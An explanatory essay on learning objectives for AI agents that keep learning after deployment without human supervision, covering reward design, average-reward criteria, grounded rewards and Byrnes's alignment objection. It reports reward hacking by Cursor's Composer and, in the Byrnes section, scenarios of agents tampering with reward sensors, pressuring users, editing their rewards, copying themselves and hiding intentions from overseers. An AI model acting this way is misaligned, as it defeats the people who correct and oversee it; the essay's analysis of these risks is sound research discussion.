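# Choosing learning objectives for an agent that must keep learning without human supervision

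## What it means to learn without a supervisor

Continual learning is learning that goes on throughout an agent's use, with no final trained version. For most artificial intelligence systems, engineers instead collect data, train and test a model, and release a copy that stays the same until they train a successor. A system that keeps learning after release needs a signal to learn from, and getting one is hardest when no person is there to provide it.

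Suppose a wholesaler installs a software agent in January to answer customers' questions about orders and to repair the scripts behind the order database. In April an engineer renames half the tables. In July the company changes its returns policy, and in September it buys a competitor whose customers use different part numbers. Nobody grades the agent's answers during the year, so by December it has to find out for itself which of the things it learned in February are still useful and which are false.

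*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests a small version of this situation. An agent answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may run up to fifteen exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. The agent must discover for itself that the tables store prices in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. The leading models tested often kept relying on wrong early assumptions about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, and the wholesaler's agent would not get that feedback.

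### What people supply during training

A supervisor is a person who labels data, scores behaviour, sets tasks or resets the agent while it learns. Supervisors usually also decide when training ends.

A label is the right answer for a particular input, such as "refund request" for a message. An agent without labels sees only the message and what happened next, and may never see the right answer. But if the agent predicts its next observation, that observation always serves as the label, and no person has to supply it. This is much of the appeal of prediction as an objective.

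Scores carry less information than labels because a low score does not show what would have earned a higher one, but they still separate good outcomes from bad. Without them, the agent can learn what its actions lead to but not whether anyone wanted those results. For example, a support ticket that closes because the customer is satisfied looks much like one that closes because the customer gave up.

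People also choose which tasks the learner practises and in what order. Without that guidance, the wholesaler's agent might practise the tasks that come in most often, or those it already does well, and never work on the rare failure that costs the company most.

In training, engineers can reset the environment to a known state and let the agent try again. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave their language-model agent sixteen parallel attempts at a task, each in a fresh session. One of their training methods, GRPO, needs repeated attempts because it compares each one with the average of its group. An agent at work gets one try at each situation, because real environments offer no easy way to start over, as Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLaaS*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in *The next big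 breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*: a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that rehearsed the same checkout on its live site. Resets also let engineers undo an agent's mistakes in training, whereas if the wholesaler's agent deletes an order table with no backup, the table can't be recovered.

Engineers also decide when to stop training a model, and they compare saved versions and keep the best one. If learning never stops and nobody compares versions, a bad update becomes the starting point for the next one. The agent also keeps changing after it is tested, so a test it passed in January may no longer be valid in June. The goal the agent in effect pursues may shift as well, which is called goal drift.

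Learning without supervision differs from acting without it. An agent can work alone for a week and learn nothing that outlasts the job, and it can also get no signal to learn from even when a person approves its every action. The boundary between learning with and without supervision is blurred when people supervise in advance. If an engineer writes a set of tests and then leaves, her tests still supervise the agent by scoring its code, as long as they describe what the company needs.

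### The parts of a learning agent

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose. For an agent built on a language model, the policy can be written $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$, the probability of taking action $a$ given the context $c$. Here $c$ is the model's input text, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

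Mirtaheri and colleagues observe that, under the formula, experience can affect later behaviour in two ways when the model's design stays fixed. A weight update changes $\theta$, and with it the agent's response to every context. Stored text memory changes $c$ but not $\theta$. The agent keeps notes or records of past attempts, and the system adds some of them to the model's context when a new task arrives. In the wholesaler's case, a note might read "since April, table ord_2 is called orders_eu". Anyone can read and delete that note, whereas a weight update with the same effect would be spread over many numbers that have no meaning individually.

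Many agents also have a world model, which they learn and use to predict what they will observe after an action. A good one for this company would predict an error message after a query to the old table name, but it wouldn't rate the error as good or bad. That rating comes from reward, a number the agent tries to collect as much of as it can over time. Extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent and represents success at something its designers want, such as a completed payment. The agent computes intrinsic reward from its own predictions, beliefs or abilities. For example, an agent might give itself a point whenever a customer's reply differs from its forecast, and it might earn many points this way even if the company is losing money.

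A learning objective is the quantity that an agent's updates and actions are tuned to increase or reduce, and reward is one example. The evaluation criterion, the standard by which the wholesaler judges the agent, could be entirely different, such as how many customers the wholesaler still has at the end of the year.

Non-stationarity means change over time in the world, or in the data the agent receives from it. The renamed tables are a simple example. The agent can also cause the change itself. If it handles simple questions well enough that customers stop asking them, the questions it still receives will be mostly hard ones.

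Several candidate objectives use a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, its surprise in bits is $-\log_2 p(x)$, and the entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Suppose four kinds of customer request are equally likely. Each has a surprise of 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify one of the four. If one kind makes up 70% of requests and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. If the kind is certain in advance, the entropy is zero.

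### How far deployed systems learn in 2026

Most deployed agents learn very little, if learning means a change in the weights. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents run on models whose weights developers fix at deployment and then update infrequently, if at all. Praising a chatbot does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Human feedback shapes the model in large batches before release, and the apparent memory of a chat product is a separate database that the system consults. Developers also keep the weights fixed because hostile users could otherwise retrain the model by talking to it.

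The limited learning that agents do happens mostly in text rather than in changes to their weights. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes large stores of text files that software inserts into an agent's context, sometimes at the wrong moment, so that an old fact about a user's job search turns up in an answer about fruit flies. People can inspect and edit this text and pass it from one agent to another, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) notes. A weight update needs training machinery, may erase older skills, and requires new safety tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so an update can overwrite that too.

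*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got markedly worse. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step.

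Composer keeps learning after release, but with a great deal of supervision. Users supply the scores and the tasks, and engineers supply the tests. Engineers also had to repair the reward. At first their system discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The engineers noticed and began to count invalid calls as failures, but in the wholesaler's case nobody would be there to notice.

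### Whether longer contexts make weight updates unnecessary

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks they may come close. In February 2026 he told Patel that learning within the context resembles human learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Together with the broad knowledge that models acquire in training, he said, this may be enough for most purposes, and longer contexts are an engineering problem. He pointed to programming, where a model reads a codebase into its context and picks up at once what a new employee might need six months to absorb. (Anthropic is working on continual learning in a single model as well, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two.)

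Patel replied that a codebase is an unusual workplace because much of what a worker needs is already written down in it. A video editor learns an employer's taste over months, and that taste isn't written in any file. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that such lessons have to be trained into the weights, because a context that grows with every user and every task does not scale, and because compressing experience helps a learner generalise from it. The disagreement seems to be about how much of a job can be put into words and how much of that text a model can use at once. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* allows for a middle course, in which a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later trains the weights on them. It also suggests that the hard boundary between the two kinds of learning is artificial and that animals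 do not have one.

Experiments so far support both learning in context and updating weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a small language model through 109 tasks in four environments. It succeeded 28.8% of the time with no learning, 37.0% with the best weight updates alone, 49.4% with its successful past attempts in context, and 51.6% with both. Context helped more than weight updates, which improved the result modestly when added to it. But with context, the agent increasingly submitted answers on the database tasks without first running a query to check them. Weight updates by GRPO restored much of the checking.

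Fallah and colleagues found the reverse, that updating a model's weights worked better than putting past examples in its context. Their model had to follow a set of rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as the first improved. The final success rate was 75.2% with weight updates, 24.1% with past examples in the context, and 27.2% with no learning. The weight updates used self-distillation, which trains a model towards the predictions it makes when it can also see how an attempt turned out. Used alone in the four environments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, the same method did slightly worse than no learning. The better place to store experience therefore appears to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether an opponent adapts to the agent.

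None of this evidence comes close to covering a year of work. The longest stream in the main comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues had 44 tasks. Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the whole history in context beat systems built to manage memory, but the best result captured only 25.4% of the possible improvement. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that continual learning does not strictly require weight updates, but concedes that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments.

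All three experiments also relied on a grader or verifier to mark each attempt. An agent that can store what it learns in both its context and its weights still needs a way to tell which experiences to learn from and what to learn from them.

### A machine with three levers

The choice of signal is easier to examine in a small example, where an agent faces a machine with three levers. At each step, the agent pulls one lever and sees either heads or tails.

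- Lever A lands heads with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1. Someone set it before the agent arrived, each setting was equally likely, and the agent does not know which one it got.
- Lever B is a fair coin, and the agent knows that it is fair.
- Lever C always lands heads, and the agent knows this too.

The agent can learn more only from lever A, because lever B stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it and lever C's outcome was certain from the start. Neither heads nor tails has any value unless a designer attaches a reward to it.

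A supervisor could tell the agent which lever to pull. Without one, the learning objective determines the choice, and an agent that pursues its objective well will keep pulling the lever that the objective favours, whether or not anyone would have wanted it to. The wholesaler's agent has the same problem, with far more actions to choose from. Which signal should drive learning when no person supplies one? Can prediction or information gain (how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs) replace reward?

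## Deciding how a lifetime of learning will be judged

The designer has to decide how to judge the agent's work over a year before choosing the signal it will learn from. If the wholesaler's criterion is how many customers it still has in December, the agent can hardly learn from that number directly, because it arrives once a year and depends as much on prices and competitors as on the agent. The designer therefore needs something the agent can measure every day, and some reason to think that an agent pursuing the daily measure would also do well on the yearly one.

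Most work on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, gives the agent the designer's own goal as its reward. This can be a poor choice for an agent with limited abilities, even though it seems safe.

### When a different reward serves the designer better

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as a search problem. A fitness function $F$ scores the agent's whole history $h$ by the designer's standard. The optimal reward for an agent $A$ is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when $A$ learns from it, averaged over the environments the designer cares about:

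$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid A \text{ learns from } r\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of rewards under consideration. The formula doesn't require the best reward to resemble $F$, and the best reward for one agent may be wrong for another.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The penalty lets the animal learn at once that drinking is worthwhile, instead of having to work this out from a meal many steps later. When the penalty was too large, however, the animals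 did not eat often enough.

A second experiment comes closer to an agent that works without a supervisor. Closed boxes held food only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so for the first 10,000 steps no action could raise fitness. The best reward function favoured opening boxes even when they were empty. Agents with that reward had learned to open boxes by the time food appeared and began eating at close to their full rate, while agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn to open them.

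Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) traced this to the agent's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Their simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It sees the worm only when it reaches the worm's square, and it cannot remember where it has already looked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms per step as possible.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
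|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded for eating, and more heavily for actions it has not tried lately | 0.0745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The bird given exactly the designer's goal did about 700 times worse than one moving at random. Adding a reward for neglected actions made up for the bird's lack of memory by sending it round all the corridors.

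Another of their birds could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept going in and out on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other. The best reward for this bird carried a heavy penalty for prediction error, which made the bird walk round the room and eat 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. A good intrinsic reward thus pushed one agent towards whatever it had neglected but kept the other away from what it could not predict, so rewarding curiosity would have been wrong for the second bird.

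These results have two limits. First, when the bird could see the worm and plan eight moves ahead, which is as far as that task requires, the designer's own reward worked perfectly and no substitute improved on it. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds for unlimited agents in general. Second, both groups found their rewards by simulating many lifetimes and scoring each by the designer's standard. This is supervision in advance, and the resulting reward suits the simulated worlds. For example, if thirst stopped interfering with meals, the reward given to the animal on the grid would still send it to the water.

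### Long-run average reward under a limit on computation

The criterion still needs a definite form. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose one for continual learning in general. Researchers had mostly tested for particular behaviours, such as accuracy on old tasks or speed on new ones, without a common measure of how much each one matters. Kumar and colleagues use the average reward that a policy $\pi$ collects over an endless life:

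$$\max_\pi \; \liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T\right]}{T} \quad \text{subject to a limit on computation.}$$

$R_1$ is the reward for the first step, $R_2$ for the second and so on, and $T$ is the number of steps so far. If the average never settles, the limit inferior is the lowest level the average keeps returning to. The limit on computation might be a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step.

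The idea of judging an agent relative to its resources is older. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argued that no agent can be perfectly rational in a non-trivial environment, because choosing an action takes computation, which takes time. They also rejected the weaker standard of eventually finding the right choice, since a chess program that meets it may take $10^{50}$ times too long to move. They proposed looking instead for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

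The formula implies that some forgetting is harmless. Suppose the agent loses $c$ units of reward each time it has to relearn something it forgot. If this happens $n(T)$ times in $T$ steps, forgetting lowers the average reward by $c\,n(T)/T$. For knowledge that the agent will need only a few more times, or never, this goes to zero as $T$ grows. The wholesaler's agent loses nothing by forgetting the table names that the engineer replaced in April, so a test that penalized it for this would measure the wrong thing.

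If knowledge is needed every $P$ steps and relearning it loses $c$ units each time, forgetting it loses an average of $c/P$ units per step. For example, if relearning the annual stocktake loses 73 units, forgetting it loses 0.2 units a day. The agent should remember the stocktake if the memory has no better use, and forget it if the same space could hold something worth 0.5 units a day. The faster the agent can relearn something, the less reason it has to remember it. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a competent programmer who has forgotten a language can relearn it at the start of a year-long project and still do the project well. Predicting what will recur, such as questions about ice cream in summer, also helps the agent decide what to keep.

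All of these trade-offs come from the limit on computation. With unlimited computation and memory, the agent could store every observation and retrain from scratch after each one, so it would never have to give up old knowledge to make room for new.

The criterion also ignores any finite loss, because a finite loss averaged over an endless life is zero. If one of two otherwise identical agents makes the same bad choice for its first 10,000 steps, both end up with the same average. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that it matters less in continual learning than elsewhere. In a world that keeps changing, a slow learner incurs losses after every change, and these repeated losses lower the average. Their argument does not cover a disaster that happens only once.

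### Tracking and converging

An agent may have reason to keep learning even when the world follows fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues describe a program that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network learns both patterns and can then stop. A network too small to hold both does best by relearning each pattern when its season arrives.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think that most agents are in the small network's position. Amii (2023), a machine-learning institute in Alberta, summarised their big world hypothesis for a talk by Javed as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent cannot represent the best policy, let alone find it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with both, they extend the comparison to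 simulators. If no simulator comes close to the world's complexity, training in advance cannot cover everything, and the agent has to keep updating its approximations. The hypothesis does not cover every problem; programmers have solved checkers, for instance, and a program that plays it perfectly has nothing left to learn.

A single number is enough to show the difference between an agent that converges and one that tracks. Suppose the agent estimates a quantity $x$ and corrects its estimate $\hat x$ after each observation:

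$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x + \alpha\,(x - \hat x).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each observation moves the estimate. If $\alpha$ is $1/n$ at the $n$th observation, the estimate is the average of all observations so far, and it moves less over time. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.5, each observation halves the remaining error.

Let $x$ be 0 for 100 steps and then 1. Ten steps after the change, the running average is 10/110, or about 0.09, while the estimate with a constant step size of 0.5 is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, which is within 0.001 of the true value, 1. The running average takes 100 steps after the change to reach 0.5 and 900 to reach 0.9.

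Tracking does worse than averaging when the world is noisy but stable. For lever B, the fair coin in the three-lever machine, the running average after 100 pulls is typically within about 0.05 of one half. A tracker with step size 0.5 still jumps with every toss and typically misses by about 0.29. The better method depends on how often the world changes and how noisy it is, and the designer may not know either in advance.

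Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar comparison with whole policies. Their agent moved around a grid whose walls and rewards switched among ten arrangements with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent was not told which arrangement was in force. One learner kept its step size at 0.1 and another reduced it gradually to zero. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size collected more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

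*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats any agent as searching through a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be one such behaviour. An agent stops learning if it settles on one of them for good. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever settles.

Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on the basis. For example, a language-model agent might have frozen weights but keep adding to its notes. If the basis consists of settings of the weights, this agent has settled on one and stopped learning. But it may go on searching forever if each behaviour in the basis is a fixed set of weights with a fixed set of notes. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence but argue that the choice of basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, because designers can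 build only certain kinds of agent.

Kumar and colleagues' criterion builds on the definition by Abel and colleagues, making computation the limiting resource. Abel and colleagues allow almost any reward-based measure of performance and assume that a reward function can express all the agent's goals. Under their definition, an agent that switched pointlessly between two bad policies forever would qualify as a continual learner, so requiring only that an agent never stop learning leaves the purpose of that learning unspecified.

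### What changes after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that most deployed agents face a continual learning problem, and name four sources of non-stationarity. The agent's own actions change what it will meet next. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, each match between a driver and a rider moves the driver, which changes the matches possible afterwards. The environment also changes independently of the agent, as when machinery wears or demand shifts with the season. Goals change when the people in charge revise their priorities or a regulator sets new rules. Finally, new situations arise that no finite period of training included.

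The wholesaler's agent would encounter all four within its first year, including the harder questions it gets as a result of its own success and the competitor's unfamiliar part numbers.

Behdin and colleagues argue that a company gives up performance if it freezes its agent in what they call measurable deployment, where the agent still receives a reward it can trust after release. Lyft, for example, could see which matches led to completed rides. They concede that in other deployments the reward may be infrequent or false, and that "when reward is absent entirely, there is nothing to learn from." A robot vacuum cleaner in a factory has instruments all around it to score its work, but in a home it gets feedback only now and then, and a worn sensor may give a false score.

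Prediction needs no reward, so the last claim is too strong about prediction, but it is right about what the agent ought to pursue. The agent can discover the renamed tables for itself because its old queries return errors. But if the wholesaler's managers decide in July that keeping small customers now matters more than fast replies, the database and the customers' messages may look the same as they did in June. Better prediction would not reveal the decision unless the agent received a reward or an instruction that reflected it.

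### What the designer has to write down

Even for an agent with a long life, designers must choose the time horizon over which to judge it. Suppose the agent could spend its first 30 days asking customers detailed questions, losing 100 units in goodwill, and then gain one unit a day from what it had learned. Over 90 days the plan loses 40 units, and over a year it gains 235. If the measure is average reward over an endless life, the plan is better however large the initial loss. Discounting, which multiplies rewards by a factor below one for each step of delay, gives more weight to the near future. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a loss one year away counts for less than 3% of its size.

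The resource limit has to be explicit because it can decide which agent looks better. With enough memory, the large electricity network beats the small one that relearns every season. Kumar and colleagues deliberately don't specify which resource is limited, since the bottleneck may be processing, memory or communication, depending on the machine. A wholesaler has to be more specific, because if its criterion counts only results, an agent that rents ten times as many servers for a slightly better result will look like an improvement.

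Irreversible harms need their own entry because average reward handles them badly. Average reward suits worlds in which an agent can recover from its mistakes, and Behdin and colleagues warn that shutdowns and permanent failures break this condition. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance each day of permanently destroying the order records, and another has a 0.001% chance. If the company earns nothing once the records are gone, both agents have a long-run average reward of zero, even though the first takes about 100 days on average to destroy them and the second about 100,000. Behdin and colleagues recommend considering other measures, such as deviation regret, which judges an agent on the situations it meets and not only on its long-run reward.

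Judging policies by expected value can also favor one that risks ruin. A policy that earns 12 units a day with probability 0.9 and bankrupts the company at once with probability 0.1 has an expected average of 10.8, which is higher than a certain 10. The wholesaler has only one company to lose and might reasonably prefer the certain 10. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the performance measure of Abel and colleagues as the risk-neutral case of a more general assessment of risk. A designer who is not neutral about ruin has to make that preference explicit, for instance by ruling out any action that could delete records without a backup.

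The designer must also decide whose interests count. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, reward represents the preferences of the agent's designer, who may not be the person the agent affects. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft's system raised revenue by more than $30 million a year while shortening pickup times and making better use of drivers' time. They also report that Lyft's engineers consider such across-the-board gains rare. When interests conflict, the criterion must specify how much a customer's wasted hour weighs against a completed sale, and who may change that weighting after release. If the wholesaler counts only completed orders, an agent that makes orders hard to cancel will score well.

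## Rewards the agent can collect without a person

The wholesaler's agent can count completed orders, refunds, script errors, late deliveries and customers who order again, all without a person's help. Each could serve as an extrinsic reward that needs no supervisor during the year, so perhaps the designer can keep using reward and have instruments measure it.

Reward is worth keeping mainly because it directs learning toward something the designer wants. Suppose the designer of the three-lever machine gives the agent a reward of 1 for every head. Lever C yields 1 on every pull and lever A yields at most 0.9 on average, so the agent pulls C forever and never finds out how lever A was set. It loses no reward by not knowing, because no setting of A would make it better than C.

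Richard Sutton generalised this in his 2004 reward hypothesis, which proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposed that intelligence can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal takes many skills to achieve in a complicated world. For example, an agent rewarded only for completed orders has reason to learn the database, the returns policy and how to calm an angry customer.

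The reward hypothesis is about whether a suitable numerical reward exists, and *Reward is enough* is about what an agent would learn by pursuing one, but neither specifies which reward a designer should use.

### When one number can express a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a suitable reward exists. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does over some period. Because outcomes are uncertain, the ranking also has to cover gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

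- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

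The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice and guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories. The fifth lets the utility break up into rewards for single steps:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$, and $r(t)$ is the reward for that step.

An ordinary business rule can break independence. Suppose the wholesaler wants as much profit as possible, provided the agent wrongly refuses at most one refund a day on average. Plan A earns 200 a day with one wrongful refusal, and plan B earns 300 with two. A is better because B exceeds the limit. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides each morning whether the agent follows its plan or stays switched off, earning nothing and refusing nobody. Plan A then averages 100 a day with half a wrongful refusal, and plan B averages 150 with one. Both are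 within the limit, so B is now better. No reward can produce this reversal, because the coin toss halves each plan's expected reward and then adds the same amount to both.

The wholesaler could replace the limit with a penalty of, say, 150 units per wrongful refusal, but this could favor a plan that the limit forbids. Plan A would be worth 50 and plan B nothing, which looks right, but a plan that earned 1,000 with four refusals would be worth 400 and beat both.

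The fifth condition can fail when the right action depends on an earlier one. Suppose the agent must offer two branches of the same firm the same discount, and either 5% or 10% will do. At the second branch, the agent must get more reward for repeating the first discount than for offering the other one. A reward that depends only on the latest offer cannot do this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no reward of this kind and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task has one. For the discount rule, the designer can easily fix the problem by letting the reward also depend on a record of the earlier offer.

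Completeness is harder to repair. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode a goal only if everything at stake is comparable on one scale. A wholesaler with no view on how many late deliveries are as bad as one leaked customer record must decide before it can write the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues on similar grounds against Silver and his co-authors, who hold that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and regard methods that keep objectives separate as solutions for special cases.

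An agent working alone may also be unable to compute a reward that its designer could. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to goals that belong to a designer, and the reward then depends on the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent's. For example, a suitable reward may exist for a designer who knows whether a customer left satisfied, but an agent that sees only a closed ticket cannot compute it.

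### Letting the world supply the measurements

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), propose that agents learn mainly from grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment. They contrast these with the judgement of an expert who rates an action before seeing its results. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. Under their proposal, an agent that writes a cake recipe should get its reward from people who have eaten the cake. They also list dozens of possible signals, including sales, error rates, exam results and energy consumption.

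A single reward signal would be too narrow for an assistant that has to do whatever its users ask. One proposal is a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. For a user who asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user later reports dissatisfaction, the network changes how it selects or combines the signals.

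This gives two levels of optimisation. On the lower level the agent learns a policy that maximises the current reward, and on the upper level the system adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy pleases the user. One way to write their proposal is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \pi_\phi\right], \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_\phi(t)\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward network, $r_\phi$ for the reward it computes, $\pi_\phi$ for the policy that the reward leads to, and $U$ for the user's feedback.

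Suppose the wholesaler's network starts by giving one point for each completed order and one for each closed ticket. If the agent closes tickets quickly, it completes 40 orders and closes 100 tickets a day, for 140 points. If it solves customers' problems first, it completes 50 orders and closes 60 tickets, for 110 points, so it chooses speed. Customers complain, and the upper level cuts the weight on closed tickets to 0.1. Speed now earns 50 points and solving problems earns 56, so the agent switches to solving problems first.

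Human feedback comes back in on the upper level, where the complaints changed the weight. People also state the goal to begin with, and some of the grounded signals, such as exam marks or reports of pain, come from people too. Silver and Sutton want a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning without it, which is a different aim from having no human data at all. If the wholesaler's customers never complained, or nobody passed their complaints on, the weight would stay at one and the agent would go on closing tickets too fast. (Whether customers' ordinary replies could stand in for deliberate feedback is a separate problem.)

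If this failure occurred, the reward would visibly rise while quantities it leaves out got worse. For instance, the number of closed tickets would rise, but more customers would write twice about the same order.

Silver and Sutton concede that long periods of autonomous action leave people fewer chances to intervene. But they see a safety benefit in a reward that can change. For example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the system could change the agent's reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They expect such corrections to happen gradually, through trial and error, and admit that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

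### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that powerful agents will learn mostly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the plan for steering them would fail.

He begins with reward hacking, which he also calls specification gaming. A reward function is code that reads instruments, and the agent can tamper with them. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward for teaching Spanish is an exam result, the agent can bribe the examiner. User feedback does not remove the problem, because the agent can pressure the user into giving good reports.

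Byrnes reads the proposal, tentatively because it is brief, as having the upper level choose how much weight to put on each of perhaps a hundred signals. If every available weighting leads to dangerous behaviour when an agent maximises it, choosing carefully among them doesn't help. He supports the claim that every weighting does with examples and a challenge to write down a reward he cannot game, but he doesn't prove it. A new weighting did help in the wholesaler's case, but that agent had only two ways of working, and the more strategies an agent can find, the more likely it is that one of them scores well for the wrong reason.

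His next step concerns agents that misjudge plans even though the reward function is right. A reward function scores what has happened, so to choose between plans many agents consult a value function, a learned estimate $V$ of the reward still to come. After each step they correct it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right],$$

where $s$ is the old situation, $s'$ the new one, $r$ the reward, $\alpha$ the step size and $\gamma$ the discount. The estimate is reliable in familiar situations and may be badly wrong in new ones, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

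Suppose the wholesaler's agent has been rewarded for deleting stale files and so expects +5 from deleting an old-looking order table. The table is the only copy, and the agent receives −100, with no later reward to follow. With a step size of 0.5, its estimate falls to $5 + 0.5(-100 - 5) = -47.5$. The agent will not repeat the mistake, but this does not restore the table. Byrnes worries about more serious cases, such as a plan to copy the agent to another machine or to edit its reward function, where correcting the agent afterward is too late. He compares editing the reward function to taking an addictive drug, which people avoid because it conflicts with their present values, even though it would reward them. An agent might protect its present values from its designers in the same way.

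Engineers usually deal with both failures by trial and error. They run the agent, watch it, switch it off when it misbehaves and change the reward, as Cursor's engineers did when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working, and to stay profitable, for quite a while. It stops working when the agent plans well enough to treat the engineers as another obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while being watched, hide its intentions and gather resources until nobody can switch it off.

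He also doesn't expect kindness to appear without some new technique. Most people who see a friend join an ice cream queue feel some pull to join it too, but an agent without social drives learns only that the queue leads to ice cream. He makes a partial exception for language models, because training on human text gives them human habits as well as knowledge. He is mainly concerned with agents whose tendencies come almost entirely from reinforcement learning. A language-model agent that kept updating on reward for years might gradually become more like them.

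### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter argued that reward hacking would limit agents' abilities as well as their safety. If agents learn to write papers that look right and code that merely passes its tests, companies will have to solve the problem before agents become very powerful, and the solution may make them safer too. Byrnes replied that people could give the agent a reward button and press it only when they were sure of the result, for instance after a billion dollars had arrived in the bank and passed inspection. Work that only looked good would then get no reward. This approach requires an agent that can learn from rare rewards. It fails once the agent can take control of the button, and it also fails for work that people can't judge reliably even afterwards, which Byrnes says includes alignment research.

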